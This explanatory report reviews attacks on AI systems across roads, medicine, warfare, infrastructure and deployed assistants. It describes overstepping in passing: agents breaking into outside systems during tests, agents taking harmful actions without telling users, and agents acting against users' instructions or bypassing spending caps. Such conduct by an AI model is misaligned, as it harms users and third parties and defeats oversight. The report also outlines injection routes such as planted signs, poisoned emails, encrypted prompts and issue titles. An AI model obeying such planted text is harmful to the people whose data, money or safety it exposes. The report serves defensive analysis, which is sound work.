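In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. An academic image classifier read the sign as a speed limit in most of the frames. The researchers used full access to the classifier to design the stickers, but then had to alter only the sign. Their experiment became the standard example of a physical attack. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving, though it demonstrated this on only one system.

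Commercial cars have mostly resisted such signs since then. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent cars from best-selling brands against the three published methods that seemed most likely to work. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed the altered signs to fool two public image models, then tested whether the signs also fooled the cars. They drove towards each sign three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the stop sign or speed limit to its driver. Of the 30 combinations of method, public model, car and sign, 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one academic model to another.

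The other two combinations both targeted the same car's stop-sign detector and worked every time. One used Eykholt's method, which had carried over to other academic models only 19% of the time. The low average therefore understates the risk to owners of that car, since every car with the same software probably has the same weakness.

Part of the explanation for the low average may be that three of the four cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. These three cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool it at every moment when it might recognise the sign. To make it see a sign that doesn't exist, the attacker needs to succeed only once. If the car has k independent chances to recognise a sign, and the attack works with probability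 q at each, then

$$P(\text{hide a real sign})=q^k \qquad P(\text{create a false sign})=1-(1-q)^k$$

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and remembers any sign it detects. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each chance will keep it hidden through all ten only 35% of the time. A false sign that fools the car 10% of the time at each chance will be detected at least once 65% of the time. Real chances are not independent, because one camera frame looks much like the next, but memory still makes hiding signs harder and faking them easier. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, some hiding attacks that had scored 50% to 90% by older measures fell to 6.6% or less.

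Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. The researchers couldn't test their signs on the cars' software and revise them, so the results are closer to those of a static test than an adaptive one. An attacker who bought one of these cars could keep trying. The tests took place at 5 miles an hour on sunny afternoons, and results might differ at night or at normal speeds.

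In all four cars the feature only assists a driver, who can still recognise a stop sign with stickers on it. A driverless car has no such backup, though it can check what its camera detects against a stored map of permanent signs. In traffic, a false sign that makes a car brake suddenly could be more dangerous than a missing one.

### Written instructions for cars and drones

Some researchers are now using vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, to plan the movements of cars and drones. They hope these models will cope better with unusual situations. But because the models can read, attackers can now also influence a vehicle by holding written instructions up to its camera.

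In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in pictures of streets and rooftops. A program searched for signs that would work across many views of a scene, because a real attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see. The attacker could query the model beforehand and knew the developer's instructions to it, but couldn't tamper with the vehicle or its software. The table shows how often the models made the attacker's chosen decision on pictures not used in the search.

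| Task | What the attacker wants | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing by drone | Landing on a crowded roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | A wrong manoeuvre, such as moving off while people cross | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a police car by drone | Following the wrong car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

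InternVL2.5, a small open model, often made the wrong decision with no sign present, which makes it unfit to drive even if nobody attacks it. The sign added only 18 percentage points to its error rate in the driving task. GPT-4o was much more reliable without signs but easier to mislead with them, probably because it reads text better.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and tested them on a small robot car with another vehicle stopped in front of it. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to continue in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with a sign beside the route. In one case, its explanation mentioned that the robot might crash but treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The percentages are poor estimates of how often a commercial car would fail today, because they count the model's decisions on photographs taken from the robot,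 not collisions, and because GPT-4o dates from 2024.

A car has to obey some of the writing it sees, so programming it to ignore all writing would not solve the problem. The hard part is telling which signs have authority. In one example in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a driving model turned right because of a billboard advertisement, although its user had asked it to go straight. In another, the same kind of model ignored a genuine road-closure sign.

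The same work proposes comparing the text with the rest of the scene. A drone could then reject a sign that calls a roof safe if its camera shows people standing there. This check can't catch a false sign that nothing in view contradicts, which may be the case with a false detour sign. In tests of AI models on wearable devices, *Devil in the Lens* (2026) found that navigation and safety judgements were among the easiest to manipulate. Planted text also worked better when it suited its surroundings, so the comparison may miss the most effective attacks.

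Developers can protect against some of these errors with simpler safeguards. An emergency brake that responds only to an obstacle's distance is unaffected by the text on a sign, so it would have stopped the robot car regardless of the language model's output. It wouldn't prevent a wrong turn onto a closed road or stop a drone from following the wrong car.

### Medical images

In 2019 Samuel Finlayson and colleagues warned in *Science* that people in medicine could have financial reasons to attack AI systems. If an insurer uses AI to decide which claims to pay, a dishonest clinic could alter an image to get a claim approved. The clinic would already have legitimate access to the image, whereas more recent studies have focused on outsiders who plant text in images or in the material that accompanies them.

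Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, 2025) made 594 attempts to get four models to overlook tumours in scans, photographs and microscope images. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, chosen because the tumours were easy to see. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, 2026) tested four models on 100 short videos of operations and bowel examinations, with tasks such as detecting bleeding or finding a needle left in the patient. In their strongest visual attack, a false status message stayed on screen throughout the video.

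| Test | Model | Errors without an attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours missed in images | Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| | GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| | Reka Core | 41% | 92% |
| Wrong answers about surgical videos | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 78% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 50% |
| | GPT-o4-mini-high | 35% | 76% |
| | Qwen 2.5-VL | 30% | 84% |

These were general models, not approved medical devices, and even without an attack they made too many errors for a hospital to rely on them. They are also older than today's best models. The newest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was the most robust on the videos, but its error rate more than doubled under the full attack. When the false message appeared in a single frame, the rate rose less, from 20% to 27% or 29%, depending on the frame.

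Planted text can fool a model without being obvious. In the cancer images, faint or tiny text fooled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as easily as large, clear text, though faint text worked much less well on the Claude models. Zhang and colleagues also disguised the false message as an ordinary equipment reading in ten videos that showed bleeding. GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the same drop as with the conspicuous message, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 100% to 93%.

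These attacks require someone to alter the image before it reaches the model. In surgery, that probably means breaking into the connection between the camera and the AI system. Scans are more exposed because hospitals receive many of them from outside clinics, sometimes on a disc. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model check the first for signs of an attack, but this worked for only one of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding ethical instructions to Claude's prompt cut successful attacks from 65% to 28%.

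Surgeons watching the screen are usually looking for bleeding and can notice it even if they miss the false text. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' argument that having surgeons watch the screen is not a sufficient safeguard because they may not notice the text. The risk is greater when staff hand a check over to the model entirely. If nurses stopped counting sponges because software did it, a false message could lead staff to leave one inside a patient.

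### Treatment advice

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice may have no expert to catch a mistake. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models, planting instructions in half of them. The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of those 108 conversations and in 4 of the other 108. They often repeated it when the patient asked a follow-up question.

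The researchers then tried one of the most dangerous cases on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were leading models at the time. A pregnant patient asked about nausea, and the attacker wanted the model to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. The attack worked in 14 of 15 runs. Without the attack, none of the models recommended the drug.

Of the 102 earlier successes, 45 involved red ginseng, a herbal remedy. Ginseng may be a more realistic danger than thalidomide for some patients, though it sounds less alarming, because anyone can buy it. To get thalidomide, a patient normally needs a doctor and a pharmacist, either of whom could prevent the mistake. Some of the simulated patients were being treated for cancer or had unexplained bleeding.

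In the tests on leading models, malicious code in the patient's browser changed messages on their way to the model. An attacker with this access could also change the model's replies, and even a perfectly robust model could not prevent that. The study is good evidence that the models would follow planted medical instructions, but weaker evidence that patients in this situation most need robust models.

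Robustness matters more when a model looks up information that strangers may have altered. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models pairs of medical guidelines, one real and one with a single harmful or misleading change. Across 500 invented cases and 10,500 choices, the models chose the altered guideline 40.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the change was a missing drug warning, they chose the altered guideline 62% of the time.

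The order of the guidelines mattered more than their content. Models chose whichever came first in 73% of cases. They were right 82% of the time when the real guideline came first, but only 37% when the altered one did. An attacker who could get a false page to the top of the search results would have a large advantage. The test was artificial in that the models had to choose one of the two and couldn't consult anything else. Omar and colleagues also didn't test doctors on the same pairs, and a missing warning is hard for anyone to spot without a reliable copy for comparison.

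### Decoys and military systems

Deception is normal in war, so a military AI system is likely to face it from the first day of use. Most of the recent public evidence concerns deception aimed at people. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), Maurin recalls that his first task at a command post in Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025 was to make a fake radio call for Russian forces to overhear. An AI system sorting intercepted calls would have received the same false information, and the call contained no hidden instructions or strange signals for it to detect.

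Decoys work in a similar way. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, published in December 2026, describes dummy launchers that Russian troops leave in plain view near well-hidden real ones. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports on mannequins in trenches and suggests, without measured results, that AI could mistake them for soldiers. Deception is also becoming a main task for uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's new plans for how it will fight, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army To Deceive*.

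A good decoy fools people as well as AI. If an army sets up three dummies for each real launcher and nobody can tell them apart, about three in four strikes will hit dummies, whether a person or a program selects the targets. AI would do worse than people only if it were fooled by decoys that people recognise. That is plausible, but showing it would require testing both on the same decoys.

Some attacks that work in a laboratory may be impractical in war. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks designed to hide objects from military AI. They found that many were infeasible because the attacker would need to know too much about the system or would have no practical way to deliver the attack. The finding is only partly reassuring, because they also noted that older methods not designed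 for AI could hide objects instead, and a targeting system that misses a tank under a camouflage net has still failed. The study also came out before armed forces began adopting large language models, which attackers can mislead with ordinary sentences.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme for testing battlefield AI. The programme's description, *SABER*, states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of such systems "remain largely unknown". In the 2025 announcement, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, the programme manager said that no well-developed capability existed to test the AI systems already in use. DARPA planned to spend 24 months building a red team and attacking ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises.

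Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that DARPA had awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for this work. A month earlier, Hegseth had ordered that new commercial models reach military users within 30 days of release. The department was therefore speeding up deployment while still developing a way to test how well its battlefield systems withstand attack.

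Very little public evidence shows how well military AI systems withstand attacks. None of these sources gives an attack success rate for such a system in the field, and armed forces have good reason to keep these figures secret. The lack of public failures and test results doesn't show whether the systems are robust or weak.

The harm from an error also varies. A missile fired at a dummy launcher wastes money and may reveal where it was fired from, but one fired at a bus that the system mistook for a launcher kills the passengers. Limits on where a weapon may fire can prevent some of these deaths, but they help least in towns, where soldiers and civilians are close together.

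### AI in power stations and water plants

Operational technology is the hardware and software that control physical machinery, such as pumps, turbines and railway signals. An operator might use AI to predict when a pump will fail, forecast demand for electricity or watch for intruders. In a well-isolated plant, outsiders can't feed inputs to these AI systems without first breaking in.

The main official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries issued in December 2025. CISA and its partners warn that a model of an industrial process can drift, becoming less accurate over time, and that AI could lead operators to bypass safety procedures. Both problems can arise without an attacker. For example, a model trained on a new pump will gradually become less accurate as the pump wears, unless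 someone updates it.

According to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch, the guidance is that operators should learn about AI's particular risks, consider whether each use is suitable, test systems continuously, keep people in charge and include AI in their emergency plans. Those plans would cover how to run the plant with the AI switched off, which is harder if the staff who used to do so have left.

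Several software checks can fail together, as a 2021 test on realistic equipment showed. Yifan Jia and colleagues attacked AI systems that monitored two small water plants built for research. Each plant also had fixed rules to catch impossible combinations of readings, such as a tank that fills while its inlet is closed. The researchers altered the data from sensors, pumps and valves in ways that reduced the AI systems' accuracy by more than 50% on average without setting off the rules.

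Blinding such a monitor doesn't cause an accident by itself, but it gives an intruder more time to cause one. The intruder must already be able to falsify the plant's data, and someone with that much access may have easier options, such as sending commands to a pump directly instead of tricking an AI system into sending them. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that attackers with network access often find ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system's software more practical than mathematical attacks on the model.

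In an isolated plant, keeping intruders out therefore matters more than making the model robust. Robustness becomes more important if the operator connects an AI agent that reads emails, suppliers' manuals or web pages and can also change the plant's settings. An outsider could then influence the machinery by writing a document that the agent reads, without breaking in.

### Where protection holds and where it fails

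The table compares what strangers can reach in each domain with what may stop an error from causing harm.

| Domain | What strangers can reach | What may stop an error | When that protection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Signs, billboards and anything else in view | A driver, a stored map or an emergency brake | The car has no driver, or the error is a wrong turn |
| Medicine | Patients' messages, outside scans and web pages | A doctor, nurse or pharmacist | Staff defer to the model, or patients act alone |
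| Weapons | Anything an enemy can build, paint or broadcast | Other sensors, an officer or limits on firing | A decoy fools all of them, or there is no time to check |
| Infrastructure | Very little, unless AI reads outside material | Slow processes and mechanical safety devices | The process is fast, or software controls the safety device |

Backup systems help only if the attack doesn't affect them as well. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, studied an AI agent that judges whether a skin lesion is cancerous in two ways. It searches for similar images and takes the most common diagnosis, and it also has a vision-language model reason about the picture. If the two disagree, the system can ask a doctor to look. But with only two possible answers, two wrong answers always agree, so the share of faulty cases that this check can catch is

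$$\frac{\text{cases with one wrong answer}}{\text{cases with one wrong answer}+\text{cases with two}}$$

The researchers planted faint text with a false diagnosis in 344 test images. When the agent cropped each picture to the lesion before searching, both answers were wrong in 55% of cases and one was wrong in about 22%, so the check could catch only 29% of faulty cases. When it searched with the whole picture, the text became too small for the search tool to read reliably. Both answers were then wrong in 35% of cases and one in about 46%. Slightly more cases were faulty than with cropping, but the check could catch 57% of them. The vision-language models were small, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger ones.

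A better backup measures something the attacker hasn't altered. Text on a picture of a lesion doesn't change the result of a biopsy, and false data doesn't change the water level that lifts a mechanical float. A mannequin that looks like a soldier on an ordinary camera may not look like one on a heat sensor, unless the enemy puts a heater inside it.

Expert review also works best when the expert's judgement is independent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. That is a higher error rate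 than a good system should have, but an attacker could exploit the same trust. Having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the AI's suggestion would preserve more of the protection that expert review provides, though it would take more of their time.

People can use these protections only when they have enough time. If a water tank takes six hours to overflow, an operator has time to notice a wrong command and close a valve by hand. A doctor can usually ask for another scan before treating a tumour, and a pharmacist can telephone the doctor about a strange prescription. A car, a missile or a fault on a power grid may leave people a second or less to respond, so the protection has to be automatic and already in place. The time available can also vary within a domain, so an AI system that plans next week's electricity supply is much easier to correct than one that opens circuit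 breakers.

Having plenty of time to catch an error may not protect people when a system is used at large scale. A hospital doctor who sees one bad recommendation can correct it and warn colleagues. But if a popular medical chatbot handled ten million conversations a month and relied on an altered guideline in one of every thousand, it would give bad advice to ten thousand people a month, each of whom would see only their own answer. Each patient might have days to ask a doctor, but few would have any reason to.

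## What attackers have done to deployed systems

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published many demonstrations of attacks on deployed AI systems and found thousands of planted malicious instructions, but confirmed losses were few and mostly small. News reports often fail to distinguish between these. In a demonstration, a security researcher may show, on a test account, that a product on sale can be fooled. A stranger may also plant malicious instructions on a web page that no agent ever obeys. A loss occurs when an attack succeeds and someone loses data or money.

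Some well-known AI incidents matter for safety but are not evidence of how well deployed systems resist manipulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of such incidents, found that nobody had planted instructions to make them do it. Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) describes criminals who used AI tools to steal payment card details, rather than attacking an AI system. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reports a leak that involved no attacker and happened after several agents shared one cloud computer.

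### Demonstrations on live products

The best-documented demonstration is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* (2025) that an outsider only had to send the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions in it and send confidential details to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click on anything and would at most have noticed what looked like a broken image.

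Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public in June. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 ("high"). Neither score measures how often attackers exploit the flaw.

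*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that leaked emails. That attack also began with a malicious email, but the user had to click a link before any data left. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that another attack had made Copilot reveal a password. Microsoft's fixes blocked particular attack routes, but the model could still treat a stranger's text as an instruction.

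Other assistants have had similar flaws. In ShadowLeak, a malicious email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a user's Gmail account and send out what it found. SC Media reported that xAI's assistant Grok leaked users' chats after reading a web page with encrypted instructions. The encryption hid the instructions from the filters, but Grok could decode them. Glukhov and colleagues had predicted this weakness in filters in 2023.

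| Product | What it could leak | Time from discovery or report to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, earlier flaw | Emails, after a click | February to July 2024 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | Emails and files, with no click | January to May 2025 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research, ShadowLeak | Gmail messages | June to early August 2025 |
| Grok | Chats and other personal data | Reported in June 2026, still leaking in August |

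*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, Manifold Security, found that other browser extensions could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who let Claude act without asking. The flaw was in ordinary software. Anthropic's extension didn't check whether a click came from the user, so even a perfectly robust model would have had the same problem.

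Attackers can also reach an assistant through channels that people don't usually think of as messages. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, sent two cents to a customer of Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers, and put instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant could show a convincing fraudulent message inside the bank's own app. The two researchers work for a company that sells protection against such attacks, and they helped the bank fix the problem.

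These demonstrations are more realistic than many laboratory tests because the researchers had to get past real customers' protections. But they can't be used to calculate an attack success rate, because researchers publish the attacks that work and seldom mention the products that withstood them. ShadowLeak worked every time in repeated tests, but those tests came after its discoverers had found a working method.

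### Planted instructions on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) conducted a much larger search for malicious attempts. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from an October 2025 archive of the public web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. After checking the matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About eight in every million pages in the archive contained an injection.

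The table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stopping AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or job applicant | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

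Many of these people were defending their own websites against AI programs that copy content. Of the 13 injections aimed at stealing data, nine targeted only the developer's standing instructions. Khodayari and colleagues also tested a selection of the injections on 13 models. Small models given plain text followed the injections up to 8% of the time, but the rate was about 1% or less when the text kept the structure of the web page. These tests were static, and most of the attacks were crude.

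Google published a similar scan in April 2026, using monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages. It found mostly pranks, experiments, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI away. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but they were unsophisticated. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the starting number, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand.

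Both scans could miss the most dangerous attempts because they searched for known phrases, left out most social media, and had no access to private email. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes how researchers at the security company Forcepoint instead hunted for live examples on public websites. Hunting can turn up attacks that a general scan would miss, but it can't show how common they are.

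Later reports suggest that criminals are becoming more interested in indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Neither report establishes that anyone lost money.

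Attackers also target the add-ons that people install in their agents. The incident review describes a study of 98,380 public "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a new task. The study confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 600, and traced more than half of those to a single source. The registries removed all 157, but the count doesn't show how many people had already installed one.

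In July 2025 an attacker modified Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, by adding an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version to its users, but the instruction never ran because the attacker had made a programming error.

### Attacks with known victims

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) describes the clearest theft of money, which took place in May 2026. Grok's account on the social network X had a cryptocurrency wallet run by Bankrbot, a payment bot that accepted orders in public posts. An attacker posted an encoded message, and Grok decoded it in a public reply. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker tokens worth $155,000 to $200,000. The bot's developer said that 80% of the funds had been returned.

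An earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left that protection out when they rewrote the bot. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients, enforced by ordinary software, could also have stopped the payment. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classes the case as actual harm to property.

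The best account of an attack on a company comes from the victim, Cline, which makes a coding assistant. In December 2025, Cline set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could submit on its project page. The agent could also run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that an attacker could put instructions in a report's title, use the agent to tamper with files the agent shared with a more powerful program, and so steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline's software.

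A researcher, Adnan Khan, warned Cline on 1 January that one of its AI agents was vulnerable. The company didn't act until he published his findings on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. But *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports that someone else had already copied Khan's method and broken in during late January. Cline also cancelled the wrong credential. On 17 February the intruder used the one that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's software, which installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers.

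LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports that the altered version stayed available for about eight hours and that people downloaded it about 4,000 times. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw. The same access would have let a criminal distribute password-stealing software.

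The compromise of Nx, a toolkit for building software, did more harm but is weaker evidence about robustness. In August 2025, malware in Nx stole credentials from developers' computers and published them. It also tried to use the victims' AI coding assistants to find sensitive files. The attackers' code was already running on the victims' machines, so they could have searched without AI.

### Why there may be more victims than anyone knows

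The number of public cases depends on how many attacks succeed and also on whether anyone finds out. If N attacks succeed, victims notice a share d of them, and a share r of those becomes public, then

$$\text{public cases}=N\times d\times r$$

Suppose ten successful attacks are public. If victims notice half of all successful attacks and half of those become public, 40 attacks succeeded. If victims notice 5% and 10% of those become public, 2,000 succeeded. Nobody has good estimates of either rate for prompt injection, so the small number of public cases is compatible with both totals.

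Theft of money is probably much more likely to come to light than theft of data. Owners usually notice when a wallet has been emptied, and cryptocurrency transfers are public, so large thefts like the one from Grok's wallet would be hard to hide. But someone whose assistant leaks a contract still has the contract and may not notice the leak. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its own records. Agents in the 2025 competition also often took a harmful action without telling the user.

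Organisations can miss even noisy intrusions. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into systems belonging to real organisations. Two of the organisations it contacted hadn't noticed. Security teams have decades of experience detecting ordinary break-ins like these. A manipulated agent should be harder to detect, because its actions can look like its normal work.

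Many companies also lack tools designed to defend against prompt injection. In a VentureBeat survey of 100 technical decision-makers, about a third said their organisation had bought such tools. The rest said it hadn't or that they couldn't confirm it had.

Finally, agents that can do much damage are new. Attackers had little reason to attack a chatbot that could only talk, so a year with few attacks on chatbots is poor evidence about agents that can spend money.

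### Why some reports exaggerate

Much of the reporting comes from companies that sell protection. LWN took its headline about 4,000 compromised machines from grith's post of the same name (2026), which appeared beside an advertisement for grith's security product. The figure is a count of downloads, and the unwanted program was not malware. Cline, which had a reason to play the event down, described the effect on users as low. Both accounts give much the same facts, so a reader is better off relying on those than on either company's summary.

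Some reports also describe attempted attacks as successful. AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents and attributed this to Google's researchers. The researchers had found web pages containing instructions for agents, but had not found agents that obeyed them.

Demonstrations also get reported as real attacks. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but they report no evidence of attacks on customers. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the same incident monitor, lists flaws in Microsoft and Salesforce agents as an incident in which data was stolen. The stated reason is that someone had exploited the flaws in practice, which is true of any working demonstration. Counting such entries would therefore overestimate the number of victims.

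A serious flaw may also attract few criminals because other crimes pay better. *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* (White, October 2026) reports that thieves emptied more than 300 cryptocurrency wallets after someone put extra chips in the devices. They took at least $86 million, over 400 times the value of the tokens taken from Grok's wallet. Ordinary phishing can work on anyone with an email account, whereas a prompt injection works only on people whose assistant reads the message and has access to something worth stealing. As more people get such assistants, this reason to prefer other crimes will weaken.

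### Personal agents for millions of people

The number of people using personal AI agents grew quickly in late 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* points out that users face a dilemma because an agent becomes more capable as they give it more access.

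AI agents have accessed bank customers' accounts and acted independently of their users' instructions, according to sources at several banks cited in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026). These agents may have made mistakes rather than been attacked, but a bank that can't tell whether an agent is doing what its user wants will also struggle to recognise an attack.

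Rare attacks matter more when many agents browse the web. Ten million agents that each read 100 pages a day would read a billion pages daily. If they chose pages at random, then at the rates Khodayari and colleagues found, they would meet planted instructions about 8,000 times a day but attempts to steal data only about ten times. Most of those attempts would fail. In practice, though, agents visit shops and the top search results, where criminals can try to place pages.

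Researchers have begun to find weaknesses in personal agents too. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ больше нельзя верить* ("AI can no longer be trusted") that in November the security firm NebuSec demonstrated an attack on Muse in which a single web page altered the agent's memory and the user's chats went to an outside server. An attack on memory can continue after the visit to the page, because the agent may rely on the false entry in later tasks.

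Limits that users set may not protect them either. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and nine bypassed users' policies to lift caps on spending, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). No real customer lost money in the test, but the result suggests that a spending cap should be set somewhere the agent can't change it, such as at the bank.

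OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", VentureBeat reports. The company advises people to give agents narrow instructions, check confirmation requests carefully, and keep agents logged out of accounts they don't need.

### Lessons for hospitals, power grids and armies

A hospital can learn the most from these cases, because its staff may use the same kind of office assistant as other businesses and it faces many of the same criminals. EchoLeak is direct evidence that a stranger's email could have exposed confidential files. The slow repairs are just as relevant. Three of the four flaws in the table above have been repaired, and those repairs took roughly two to five months. A hospital therefore needs to be able to cut an assistant off from patients' records at once and work without it until the supplier fixes the flaw. It should also check that cancelled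 passwords and credentials no longer work, which Cline failed to do.

None of the documented attacks reached a power grid through its AI. This is weak evidence that such AI is robust, since outsiders can manipulate little in a well-isolated plant. The Cline case suggests that attackers could also reach a grid indirectly. Even if a grid operator keeps every agent away from its controls, it could still install altered software from a supplier whose own agent reads messages from the public. The operator's threat model should cover that supplier too.

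Armies can learn the least from public cases of attacks. Web scans find instructions that people have left for AI systems on public pages, but a foreign intelligence service would send them to one chosen target and try to leave no trace. It might also prefer to bribe an official or steal a password, so the lack of public cases doesn't mean that spies are secretly manipulating military AI on a large scale.

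Any of these organisations can gather better evidence about itself by having its red team plant harmless instructions in documents that its agents will read, and recording how many of the successful attacks its security staff notice. If they notice 20 out of 100, d is about 20%, and one known attack suggests that about four others went unnoticed. The share is probably lower for attackers who work harder than the red team to stay hidden.

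## When the gains from speed outweigh the risk of attack

A small chance of attack may be worth accepting in one place and not in another, depending on how much the AI system helps and how much harm an attack could do. A simple formula makes the comparison explicit. Suppose many hospitals install the same system. For each hospital and year, let b be the benefit of using it, p the chance that someone finds a working attack and uses it, s the share of hospitals that the attack hits before a fix arrives, L the loss at each hospital it hits, and r the share of that loss that the hospital can undo. Deployment pays when

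$$b > p\,s\,L\,(1-r)$$

The right-hand side is the expected loss per hospital. p can be high even if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed, because it covers every attempt by every attacker in a year.

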